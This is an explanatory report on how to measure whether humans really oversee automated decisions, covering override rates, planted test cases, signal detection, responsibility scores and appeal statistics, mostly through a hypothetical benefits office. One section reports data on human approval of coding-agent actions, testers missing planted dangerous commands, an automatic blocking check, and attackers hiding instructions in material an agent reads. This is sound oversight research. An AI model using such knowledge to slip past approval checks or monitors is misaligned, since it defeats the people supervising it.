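Two Spanish systems had similarly low override rates. RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner in Catalonia will reoffend. Prison staff disagreed with it in about 3% of cases, according to a 2021 investigation by the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. VioGén helps police assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the system's automatic result in about 95% of cases, although they could raise the risk level.

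Neither figure shows that the staff were careless. They answered the questions the systems used to calculate the scores, so the scores already reflected some of their judgement. But an officer who rarely raises a score will miss women whose risk the questionnaire underestimates, and the override rate cannot show how many there were. Finding out would require following cases in which officers kept a low score and counting later assaults, though many victims never report a second assault.

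### Frequent overrides in medicine

Doctors usually override warnings from hospital prescribing software about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The software was much simpler than current AI, but in these studies, unlike in most research on overrides, other clinicians can check from the patient's record whether the doctor was right.

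A 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues examined whether doctors' overrides of medication alerts for outpatients were appropriate. Doctors had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

The hospital should make allergy alerts more selective if doctors are nearly always right to dismiss them, and make kidney alerts harder to dismiss if doctors are usually wrong to do so. If it tried to lower its overall override rate instead, it might add a form to every alert, which would waste doctors' time on allergy alerts and might not help with kidney alerts. The benefits office should likewise break down its overrides by the reason for the refusal.

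### Do people override the right cases?

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. They found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

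The staff were making real decisions about children, and nobody had told them that the scores were faulty. Unlike many reviewers, they also had information from the call itself, and the faulty scores may have looked odd beside it. An error that fits everything else in the file would be harder to notice. The result also does not mean that staff caught most of the errors.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to compare the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their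 overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

So most of these judges resembled the reviewers in Office B. The more successful ones seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to striking events. A court that banned overrides would lose the contribution of these more successful judges, but encouraging all judges to override more would mostly add mistakes. A benefits office with only five reviewers would have to reread many months of files to find out which reviewers override well. Until then, it can at least check reviewers' stated reasons for overrides against the files.

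### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

AI agents, which use tools to take actions instead of only giving advice, now produce far more data on overrides than any public office. Until recently, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asked the user by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it when something went wrong.

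People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) to about 9%. Either measure alone would be misleading, because approvals would make it look as if users had given up control and interruptions as if they had become stricter. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead intervene when they see a problem.

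That is plausible, but not every interruption corrects a mistake. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough help to go on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups. The 9% interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many of the agent's errors people catch.

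Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so, like Office C's 1% override rate, the figure does not by itself show that human control is weak. It also excludes every action for which users had turned off the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that allow some commands to run without a request.

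However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably requests for changes rather than objections. Still, a person can read a plan and form an opinion on it, while the fortieth request to run a command mostly just gets in their way. A benefits office might get more from its reviewers by asking them once a month about the system's rules, such as how it treats gaps in a work record, than by asking them to sign off on another thousand decisions.

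Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The average user refuses 3% of all requests, and refusing at random at that rate would catch 3% of the dangerous commands, not much less than the testers caught late in long sessions.

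An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and allowed 6 that a tester blocked. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where deleting a database would not have harmed them, so developers may be more careful with their own work. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who constantly have to approve commands will stop paying attention, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, particularly about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

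On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In Claude Code, the agent can normally look for a safer route after auto mode's check blocks an action, but manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People will see fewer approval requests, and a larger share of them will be risky, so a rise in the rejection rate from 3% to 20% might not mean that people have become more careful.

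### What low, high and falling rates can mean

A very low override rate fits an excellent system with attentive reviewers, as in Office C. It also fits reviewers who have no time, fear their supervisors or sign without looking, and it fits clerks who settle their disagreements by changing the inputs. An independent estimate of the system's error rate can rule out the flattering explanation. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so

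detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If a careful rereading shows that 20% of recommended refusals are wrong, and reviewers overturn only 1% of all recommended refusals, they catch at most 5% of the wrong ones. This shows that the review is failing, but not why. A high override rate would not show that the review is working, because the extra overrides might all be of correct decisions.

A very high override rate may mean that the system is poor and reviewers are correcting its mistakes, so human control is real but takes a lot of work. Herrmann argues that an organisation whose staff must intervene repeatedly should replace or reconfigure the system. But the rate can also be high because reviewers distrust a good system, because a manager wants to see overrides, or because the system gives so many pointless warnings that people dismiss the important ones too. Rereading a sample of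 the overrides shows which ones were right.

Falling override rates are the hardest to interpret. Office A, for example, might make 60 overrides in January and 30 in June, with 25 of the June overrides being right. If the supplier had halved the number of wrong refusals to 100, the reviewers would still be catching 25% of them. If there were still 200 wrong refusals, the reviewers would be catching only 12.5%, down from 25%. The log and the results of rereading the overrides would be the same in both cases. Only the files that reviewers left alone would differ, with about 8% of them being wrong refusals after the improvement and 18% without it.

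The timing of a fall in overrides can help show whether the system has improved. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better system is a reasonable explanation for a fall over several months, but it cannot explain why the paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, since the commands had not become any safer. The benefits office can look for the same pattern by giving out claims in random order and comparing override rates in the first and last hours of the day. If reviewers override 8% of refusals at nine in the morning and 3% at four in the afternoon, a better system does not explain the drop.

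## Testing reviewers with cases whose right answer is known

A drop in overrides late in the day may mean that reviewers are tired, but the log cannot show how many wrong refusals they let through. To measure that, an office has to test its reviewers on refusals it already knows to be right or wrong. Anthropic ran a similar test by having a dangerous command slipped into each tester's coding session.

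*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which might record whether overseers have had training or whether a stop button exists. Checklists take little effort but show only whether the conditions for control are in place. Tests take time and expertise, and findings from one workplace may not hold in another. The paper suggests combining the two, using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer.

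### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer can let an error through because they missed it, or because they had doubts but kept quiet. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they object, given the evidence they see. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, and count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones.

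Suppose every refusal leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong refusals look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and the reviewer objects whenever it passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

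d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who objects at random has a d′ of zero. Reviewers who catch 25% of wrong refusals and overturn 1.25% of correct ones, like those in Office A, have a d′ of about 1.6. If they became readier to object without getting any better at reading files, the theory predicts this change for 1,000 refusals, of which 200 are wrong:

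| | Reluctant to object | Readier to object |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 25% | 61% |
| False-override rate | 1.25% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals caught | 50 | 122 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 80 |
| d′ | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The gap between the two rates more than doubles, although the reviewers are no better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Low sensitivity and reluctance to object need different remedies. Dropping a twelve-minute override form would probably make reviewers readier to object, while a complete file or training on the hospital exception should increase their sensitivity. An office that measured only how often reviewers catch wrong decisions could improve its score by telling them to object to everything.

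Reviewers can also be too ready to object. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. For refusals, it becomes

β = (correct refusals ÷ wrong refusals) × (cost of overturning a correct refusal ÷ cost of missing a wrong one)

Reviewers should object to a refusal when the evidence they see is at least β times as likely in a wrong refusal as in a correct one. If 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a missed error is four times as bad as a mistaken override, β is 1. If the system improved until only 10 in 1,000 were wrong, β would rise to about 25, and reviewers who read just as carefully should then object much less often.

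### Planting the cases

The benefits office could run a test with seeded cases in six steps.

1. Choose errors that the system really makes. Past complaints and corrected decisions will supply examples. Build each case from an old claim, with new names and dates.
2. Have two experienced people decide each claim separately, without a recommendation, and drop any claim on which they disagree.
3. Plant correct refusals as well as wrong ones. They measure the false-override rate, and they stop reviewers from assuming that any case that looks like a test must contain an error.
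4. Put the cases into the ordinary queue at random times, with the usual workload and no distinguishing marks. Tell reviewers that the office runs tests, but not when or with which cases.
5. Intercept each test decision after the reviewer signs it and before it produces a letter, a payment or an entry in anyone's record. Try the interception on a few dummy cases first.
6. Report the results separately for each type of error.

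Suppose the office plants 100 wrong refusals and 100 correct ones over three months. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each, the test would take 50 hours, or just under 3% of their working time. These are invented results for the wrong refusals:

| Planted error | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income figure does not match the payslips | 15 of 25 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| Hospital letter in the file, but exception not applied | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11% to 43% |
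| Irregular income averaged over the wrong months | 3 of 25 | 12% | 4% to 30% |
| File mentions a hospital stay, but the letter is missing | 1 of 25 | 4% | 1% to 20% |
| **All errors** | **25 of 100** | **25%** | **18% to 34%** |

The office can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss most of the planted errors. The intervals for individual error types are wide, but they still show that reviewers are much better at checking figures than at noticing a missing document. As in the reconstruction test, 20 cases per reviewer would be too few to rank reviewers.

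The overall rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. If seven in ten of the system's real errors involved a missing letter, with the rest split evenly among the other types, reviewers would catch only about 12% of them. To weight the results, the office needs to know how common each type of error is, which it could estimate by rereading a random sample of refusals. The mix of real errors will change when the supplier updates the system, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next. The Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues also treats evaluation as something to repeat.

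### Rare targets at the airport

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag needs a further search, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Bombs and guns are so rare that ordinary work gives little evidence of whether a screener would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It is meant to improve screeners' detection, and airports also use it to find screeners who detect too few threats.

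Some of the projected images look unrealistic, which may make the tests less effective. A screener who learns to recognise them could score well without being any better at finding a real knife. Reviewers could spot a planted benefits claim just as easily if its payslips were too tidy or the claimant had never written to the office before.

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and security officers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains part of the reason. When targets are rare, people report fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, declare images clear more quickly and look at fewer objects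 in each image. The formula for β would justify some of their reluctance to report targets, but not their less thorough search.

In the benefits office, only 2% of the files that reviewers see are wrong refusals. Reading a claim is quite different from searching for a knife, so the size of the effect may differ. But the office could easily try giving reviewers the recommended refusals in a separate pile, where one file in five would be wrong.

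Attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on people's answers, helped them find more rare targets, but this also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Inserting test cases is therefore better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them.

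Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers look better than they usually are. In the benefits office, the three-month test would raise the share of wrong refusals only from 20% to about 22%. But if the system got 10 refusals in 1,000 wrong, planting all 200 cases in one month would raise the share from 1% to about 9%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about AI that sorts scans by expected risk, because radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a list contains more cancers. An office with a system that is rarely wrong should plant a few cases at a time and run the test for longer.

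### How far decisions follow the output

When a reviewer misses a planted error, the office doesn't know whether they would have decided the case correctly without the machine's recommendation. To find out, the office can ask reviewers to record a decision on some test cases before they see the recommendation, then let them change their decision afterward.

Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusing 100 claims. Reviewers grant 55 of them before seeing the recommendation, but only 25 afterwards. They initially judged more than half of the claims correctly, then deferred to the system on 30 of those. If they had granted only 27 at the start, deference would explain very few of the wrong refusals. The reviewers would need better files or training, and telling them to trust their own judgement would not help.

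The office should also ask why reviewers changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, published in 2026, reports a study in which radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale, before and after seeing an AI system's output. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. The same distinction matters in benefits decisions, because a reviewer who changes a decision after the recommendation points to an overlooked payslip has used the system well, while one who changes it because "the computer is usually right" has added nothing.

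People who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to abandon it, so the result of this test may not apply to a reviewer who normally sees the recommendation first. A randomised test avoids this problem. The office prepares three versions of each test file, one recommending refusal, one recommending approval and one with no recommendation. It then randomly assigns the versions to reviewers, and no reviewer sees the same file twice.

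Reviewers might refuse 75% of claimants who are entitled to the money after a recommendation to refuse, 45% with no recommendation and 15% after a recommendation to grant. Compared with no recommendation, the wrong one causes 30 more refusals per 100 files and the right one prevents 30. Some influence is desirable, because reviewers who ignored the system would wrongly refuse 45% in every version. The office wants decisions to follow right recommendations much more often than wrong ones. It must use only test files to measure this, since a deliberately false recommendation on a real claim could leave someone without money.

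The randomised test would also give unusually direct evidence on Colorado's question of whether an output materially influences decisions. But it measures influence across many files, so it cannot establish whether the output affected a particular claimant.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Medicine has produced the most experiments of this kind. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which the EU's data protection supervisor cites, tested 27 radiologists. They first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which came with a wrong suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

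These falls are large, but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the figures to everyday practice. The AI system was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in practice.

Later studies also test reviewers without advice for comparison. The 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

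An AI system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately contained many AI errors, but reviewers may similarly check the benefits office's 9,000 recommended grants less carefully because the system found no problem with them.

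Training may not prevent these effects. Sánchez also reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Researchers gave some of them language-model advice in which they had planted serious errors in three of six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

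Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used a design close to the one proposed for the benefits office. They wrote two versions of each of 15 breast-imaging cases, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate, and randomly assigned 20 radiology residents to one of two sets. Junior residents chose the right treatment plan in 77.3% of cases with sensible estimates and 45.3% of cases with wrong ones. Advanced residents' accuracy barely differed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

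These advanced residents resisted wrong advice more reliably than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, probably in part because the errors in their study were easier to spot. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images. Advanced residents typically gave the wrong estimates the lowest possible confidence score. A detection rate depends on which errors are planted, so an office can inflate its rate by planting obvious ones.

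CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a face-recognition test and compared human judgements with those of six facial-recognition systems. People's ability varied widely, and those with the highest scores agreed most with the algorithms. Dobolyi concludes that human reviewers need to have their ability measured "just like an AI model".

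The study measured agreement and did not plant errors for people to catch, so it provides no detection rate. Its result still poses a problem for judging reviewers by their overrides, because the most capable people may agree with a good system most often.

### The share of the outcome that depends on people

Douer and Meyer, two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a single number for how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. The formula appears in Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. When a person makes the final decision after seeing one recommendation, it is

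responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the system's recommendation. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision with two possible outcomes, it is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if both are equally common. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The ratio is therefore 0 if the recommendation always predicts the decision, and 1 if it gives no information about it. The office can calculate the numerator from a log using H(Z|Y) = H(Z,Y) − H(Y). Because of a misprint, the formula in the 2019 paper subtracts the entropy of the human decision instead of H(Y).

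Suppose the reviewers change 60 of the 1,000 recommended refusals and none of the 9,000 recommended grants.

- The office sends out 940 refusals and 9,060 grants, so H(Z) is about 0.450.
- Among recommended refusals, 6% change, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.327. Among recommended grants, none is left.
- Recommended refusals are a tenth of all claims, so H(Z|Y) is 0.1 × 0.327, or about 0.033.
- The responsibility score is 0.033 ÷ 0.450, or about 7%.

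The calculation uses only the number of changes, so it measures reviewers' influence but not the quality of their decisions. The score is 7% whether they chose the 60 changes wisely or at random. Reviewers who corrected all 200 wrong refusals and changed nothing else would score only 18%. Reviewers who reversed every recommendation would score 0%, because anyone who knew the recommendation could still predict the decision perfectly.

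The score also depends on which decisions the office includes. If it left out the grants, every recommendation in the data would be a refusal. Knowing the recommendation would then remove no uncertainty, and the score would rise to 100%. Two offices can compare scores only if they count the same kinds of decisions in similar proportions. The model also assumes that the system and its users behave the same way over time, which an update or a new manager could change.

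In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. People classified items with help from systems of varying quality, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with both their measured influence and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a system much better than they were. They relied on it too little, and so had more influence than they should have. A manager who tried to maximise measured influence would encourage people to under-rely on the system in this way.

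The score is most useful for checking strong claims about human control. An office that says its staff make every decision but scores 1% should have to explain why the system's recommendations predict nearly all their decisions. The reason may be that the system is excellent, which can also explain a low override rate.

### Errors that planted cases miss

An office can plant only the errors it has thought of. If nobody suspects that the system misreads one large employer's payslips, the office won't test whether reviewers notice. It can reduce this problem by asking outsiders, such as advisers who help claimants, to design some of the cases. It should also add every newly discovered error to the next round. But planted cases cannot test whether reviewers notice errors that show only across many files, such as slightly too many refusals in one district.

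Reviewers may also behave differently because they know about the tests. Claimants benefit if reviewers read every file more carefully while the testing continues, but the results are misleading if reviewers take more care only with files that look like tests. The office can compare review times for planted and ordinary claims of similar difficulty, since a large difference would suggest that reviewers recognise the tests. At the end of the month, it can also show reviewers a mixture of old planted and ordinary files and ask which ones were planted. If they guess no better than chance, the planted files are probably disguised well enough.

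Decisions with no agreed right answer are the hardest gap to fill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that testing whether people detect unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness, and Langer, Lazar and Baum add that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. A benefits office has a similar difficulty when a rule depends on whether a claimant had a "good reason" for leaving a job. The procedure drops claims on which the two experienced assessors disagree, so the planted cases are likely to be easier than real ones, and the detection rate may be too high.

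The office can still use disputed claims in the randomised test to measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers, because this doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose reviewers refuse 70% of disputed claims after a recommendation to refuse, and 20% of the same claims after a recommendation to grant. The recommendation then determines the outcome in at least half of the disputed claims, which are the cases that most need human judgement.

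## What appeal and overturn rates reveal and hide

If the benefits office's reviewers perform like those in Office A, they stop 50 of the month's 200 wrong refusals and overturn 10 correct ones. The office then sends out 940 refusals, 150 of them wrong. Some of the 150 claimants will appeal, and most of those will win.

Organisations usually count appeals, so the overturn rate is often the first figure people quote about the quality of decisions. But it covers only the decisions that somebody challenged, and most claimants who are refused never do so.

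### Where wrong refusals drop out

A wrongly refused claimant has to get through several stages before the office corrects the decision. These invented figures follow the 150.

| Stage | Claimants left | Why others dropped out | What the office can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: reads the letter | 138 | They moved house, or could not read the language | Returned post; calls to a sample of refused claimants |
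| Understanding: sees that the refusal may be wrong and that they can appeal | 95 | The letter said only "criteria not met" | Whether people in the sample can explain the reason and the deadline |
| Filing: appeals in time | 60 | They were ill, the form was long or the sum was small | Forms started but never sent; late appeals |
| Hearing: gets a decision on the merits | 57 | They withdrew, or the office ruled the appeal out on a technicality | Withdrawals and rejections without a hearing |
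| Outcome: wins | 54 | The appeal panel made a mistake | A second reading of lost appeals; payments after a win |

Appeals correct 54 of the 150 wrong refusals, or 36%. Of the 96 claimants still without their money, 90 never appealed. Deciding every appeal correctly would therefore help at most six more people, while a clearer letter or a shorter form might help dozens.

Much of the evidence on these stages comes from American health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Patients and their doctors can appeal if the insurer denies the request.

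In 2023 Connecticut began putting information about appeals in a box on the front page of denial letters. More than 40% of the referrals to the state's health care advocate over the next two years came from people who had received the new wording, according to Barchart's *A Couple Thought They Were Stuck With a $70,000 Medical Bill*. Some of them would have found the advocate anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals the box added.

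Few patients appeal when insurers deny their claims. Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) cites an analysis of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), in which patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims. Doctors often decide not to appeal either. Shryock (2026), in *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?*, reports the reasons physicians gave the American Medical Association: 59% expected to lose based on experience, 52% lacked the staff time, and 49% said the patient's care could not wait. Staff shortages and urgent illnesses don't make a case weaker, so many of the appeals doctors never file may be good ones.

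Shryock also describes a November 2026 survey of 500 patients who had needed prior authorization. Of the 44% who appealed, 47% won, 24% lost, 20% were still waiting and 8% gave up partway. The overturn rate is 47% of all appeals but 66% of those with a decision. Penguin Ai, a company that sells prior authorization software, commissioned the survey and did not say how it found the respondents, so the 44% is not a reliable appeal rate. Even so, the overturn rate depends on whether pending and abandoned appeals are counted, so an office should report them separately.

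Karen Pollitz, who helped draft the federal rules on external review, told ProPublica that only a fraction of denials are eligible for review outside the insurer.

Even people who win an appeal may have to appeal again. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the board chair of a nursing home association, who had helped residents of his own homes appeal "up to 12 times" to continue their stays. They won every time. A resident who wins twelve appeals counts as twelve successes in the overturn rate but still has no lasting decision. The benefits office should therefore count people as well as appeals, and check whether those who won are still receiving their money three months later.

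### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Rightly refused claimants appeal too, though much less often. In the benefits office, 34 of the 790 do so, and 4 of them win because the panel makes a mistake. The office therefore hears 94 appeals and overturns 58 refusals:

overturn rate = 58 ÷ 94 ≈ 62%

true error rate = 150 ÷ 940 ≈ 16%

Applying the overturn rate to all 940 refusals would give about 580 wrong refusals, nearly four times the real number. The overturn rate is higher than the error rate because wrongly refused claimants are about nine times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones. Many of the rightly refused know they earn too much and see no point in appealing.

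Now suppose the office replaces its twelve-page appeal form with a one-page form. More people from both groups appeal, and each group wins the same share of its appeals as before.

| | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused claimants who appeal | 60 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Of those, how many win | 54 | 108 |
| Rightly refused claimants who appeal | 34 of 790 | 350 of 790 |
| Of those, how many win | 4 | 41 |
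| **Appeal rate** | 10% | 50% |
| **Overturn rate** | 62% | 32% |
| **True error rate** | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong refusals left uncorrected | 96 | 42 |

The office makes the same refusals as before, but the overturn rate falls by almost half, as it might if the office had started making much better decisions. The appeal process has improved and now corrects twice as many wrong refusals. However, the panel also hears five times as many cases and wrongly grants 37 more claims.

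Appeals alone are weak evidence of the true error rate. If the panel were always right, the 58 successful appeals would mean that at least 6% of the 940 refusals were wrong. But 846 people did not appeal, and if all of their refusals were also wrong, the error rate would be 96%.

### What Priest and Klein argued

Lawyers face the same problem when they study trials, because parties settle most disputes before a judge decides them. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that reach court are not a random or representative sample of all disputes.

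Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review published in 2025, set out how the model works. Each dispute lies somewhere on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the case lies on or beyond the standard and loses if it falls short. Both sides know the standard but can only estimate where their own case lies, and each works out from that estimate how likely the plaintiff is to win. They go to trial if

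P_p − P_d > (C − S) ÷ J

Here P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the sum in dispute. If $100,000 is in dispute and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

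Suppose the plaintiff believes the case lies exactly on the standard, while the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff estimates the plaintiff's chances at 50% and the defendant estimates them at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. If both place the case two standard deviations further towards the defendant, their estimates fall to about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but both expect the defendant to win, so they settle.

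Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%, provided both have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein thought this effect was so strong that nobody could use win rates to judge the legal standard or the quality of the cases.

Klerman and Lee find support for the claim about samples in nearly all models of litigation and in a large body of evidence. Most other models do not support the prediction of 50%, and the evidence for it is modest. Limited testing also suggests that win rates do permit some inferences.

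ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that independent reviewers in New York overturned the denial in 46.7% of the 51,394 health insurance appeals closed between May 2019 and December 2025. The similarity to Priest and Klein's 50% may be a coincidence, since the analysis found overturn rates from 30% to 78%.

The benefits office has even less reason to expect a 50% overturn rate, because it does not usually bargain with claimants. Each claimant decides alone whether the likely gain justifies the effort of appealing. Someone with a very strong case may not appeal over a small sum, while someone with a hopeless case may appeal because a year's income depends on it.

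An office that concedes strong appeals early can lower its overturn rate. If the benefits office paid 44 of the 54 deserving winners before their hearings and recorded those appeals as withdrawn, 50 appeals and 14 wins would remain, an overturn rate of 28%. The claimants would get their money sooner, but the original refusals would look much better than they were. The office should count a concession as a successful appeal.

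### Auditing refusals that nobody appealed

The office can estimate the true error rate by rereading a random sample of the 846 refusals that nobody appealed, of which 90 are actually wrong. Experienced staff would need about 50 hours to reread 200 of them without seeing the system's recommendation, and should find about 21 wrong refusals, or 10.5%. At that rate, about 89 of the 846 would be wrong. Adding the 58 successful appeals gives an estimated 147 wrong refusals out of 940, or 16%, plus or minus a little over three percentage points.

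This calculation treats the panel's decisions as correct, but 4 of the 58 winners should have lost, and 6 claimants who had been wrongly refused lost their appeals. Those mistakes nearly cancel out here, but they might not elsewhere, so the auditors should reread some appeals as well.

Auditors who only reread a file will miss evidence that was never in it. If the hospital letter is missing, even a careful auditor will agree with the refusal. The office should contact some of the people in the sample and ask for further evidence. It can then report how many refusals were wrong on the evidence in the file, and how many people were actually entitled to the money. A large difference would mean that the office needs to get better at collecting evidence, even if its reviewers assess the files well.

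The US health department's inspector general has carried out an audit of this kind on Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Of these, 247 were eligible for review, and experts in coverage rules checked each one. If the decision depended on medical need, a physician also read the records, and the treatment counted as necessary only if a panel of three agreed.

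The audit estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. Yet insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed from 2014 to 2016. The two figures cover different periods, and the 75% includes denials of payment as well as of prior authorization, but one would expect a large gap if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

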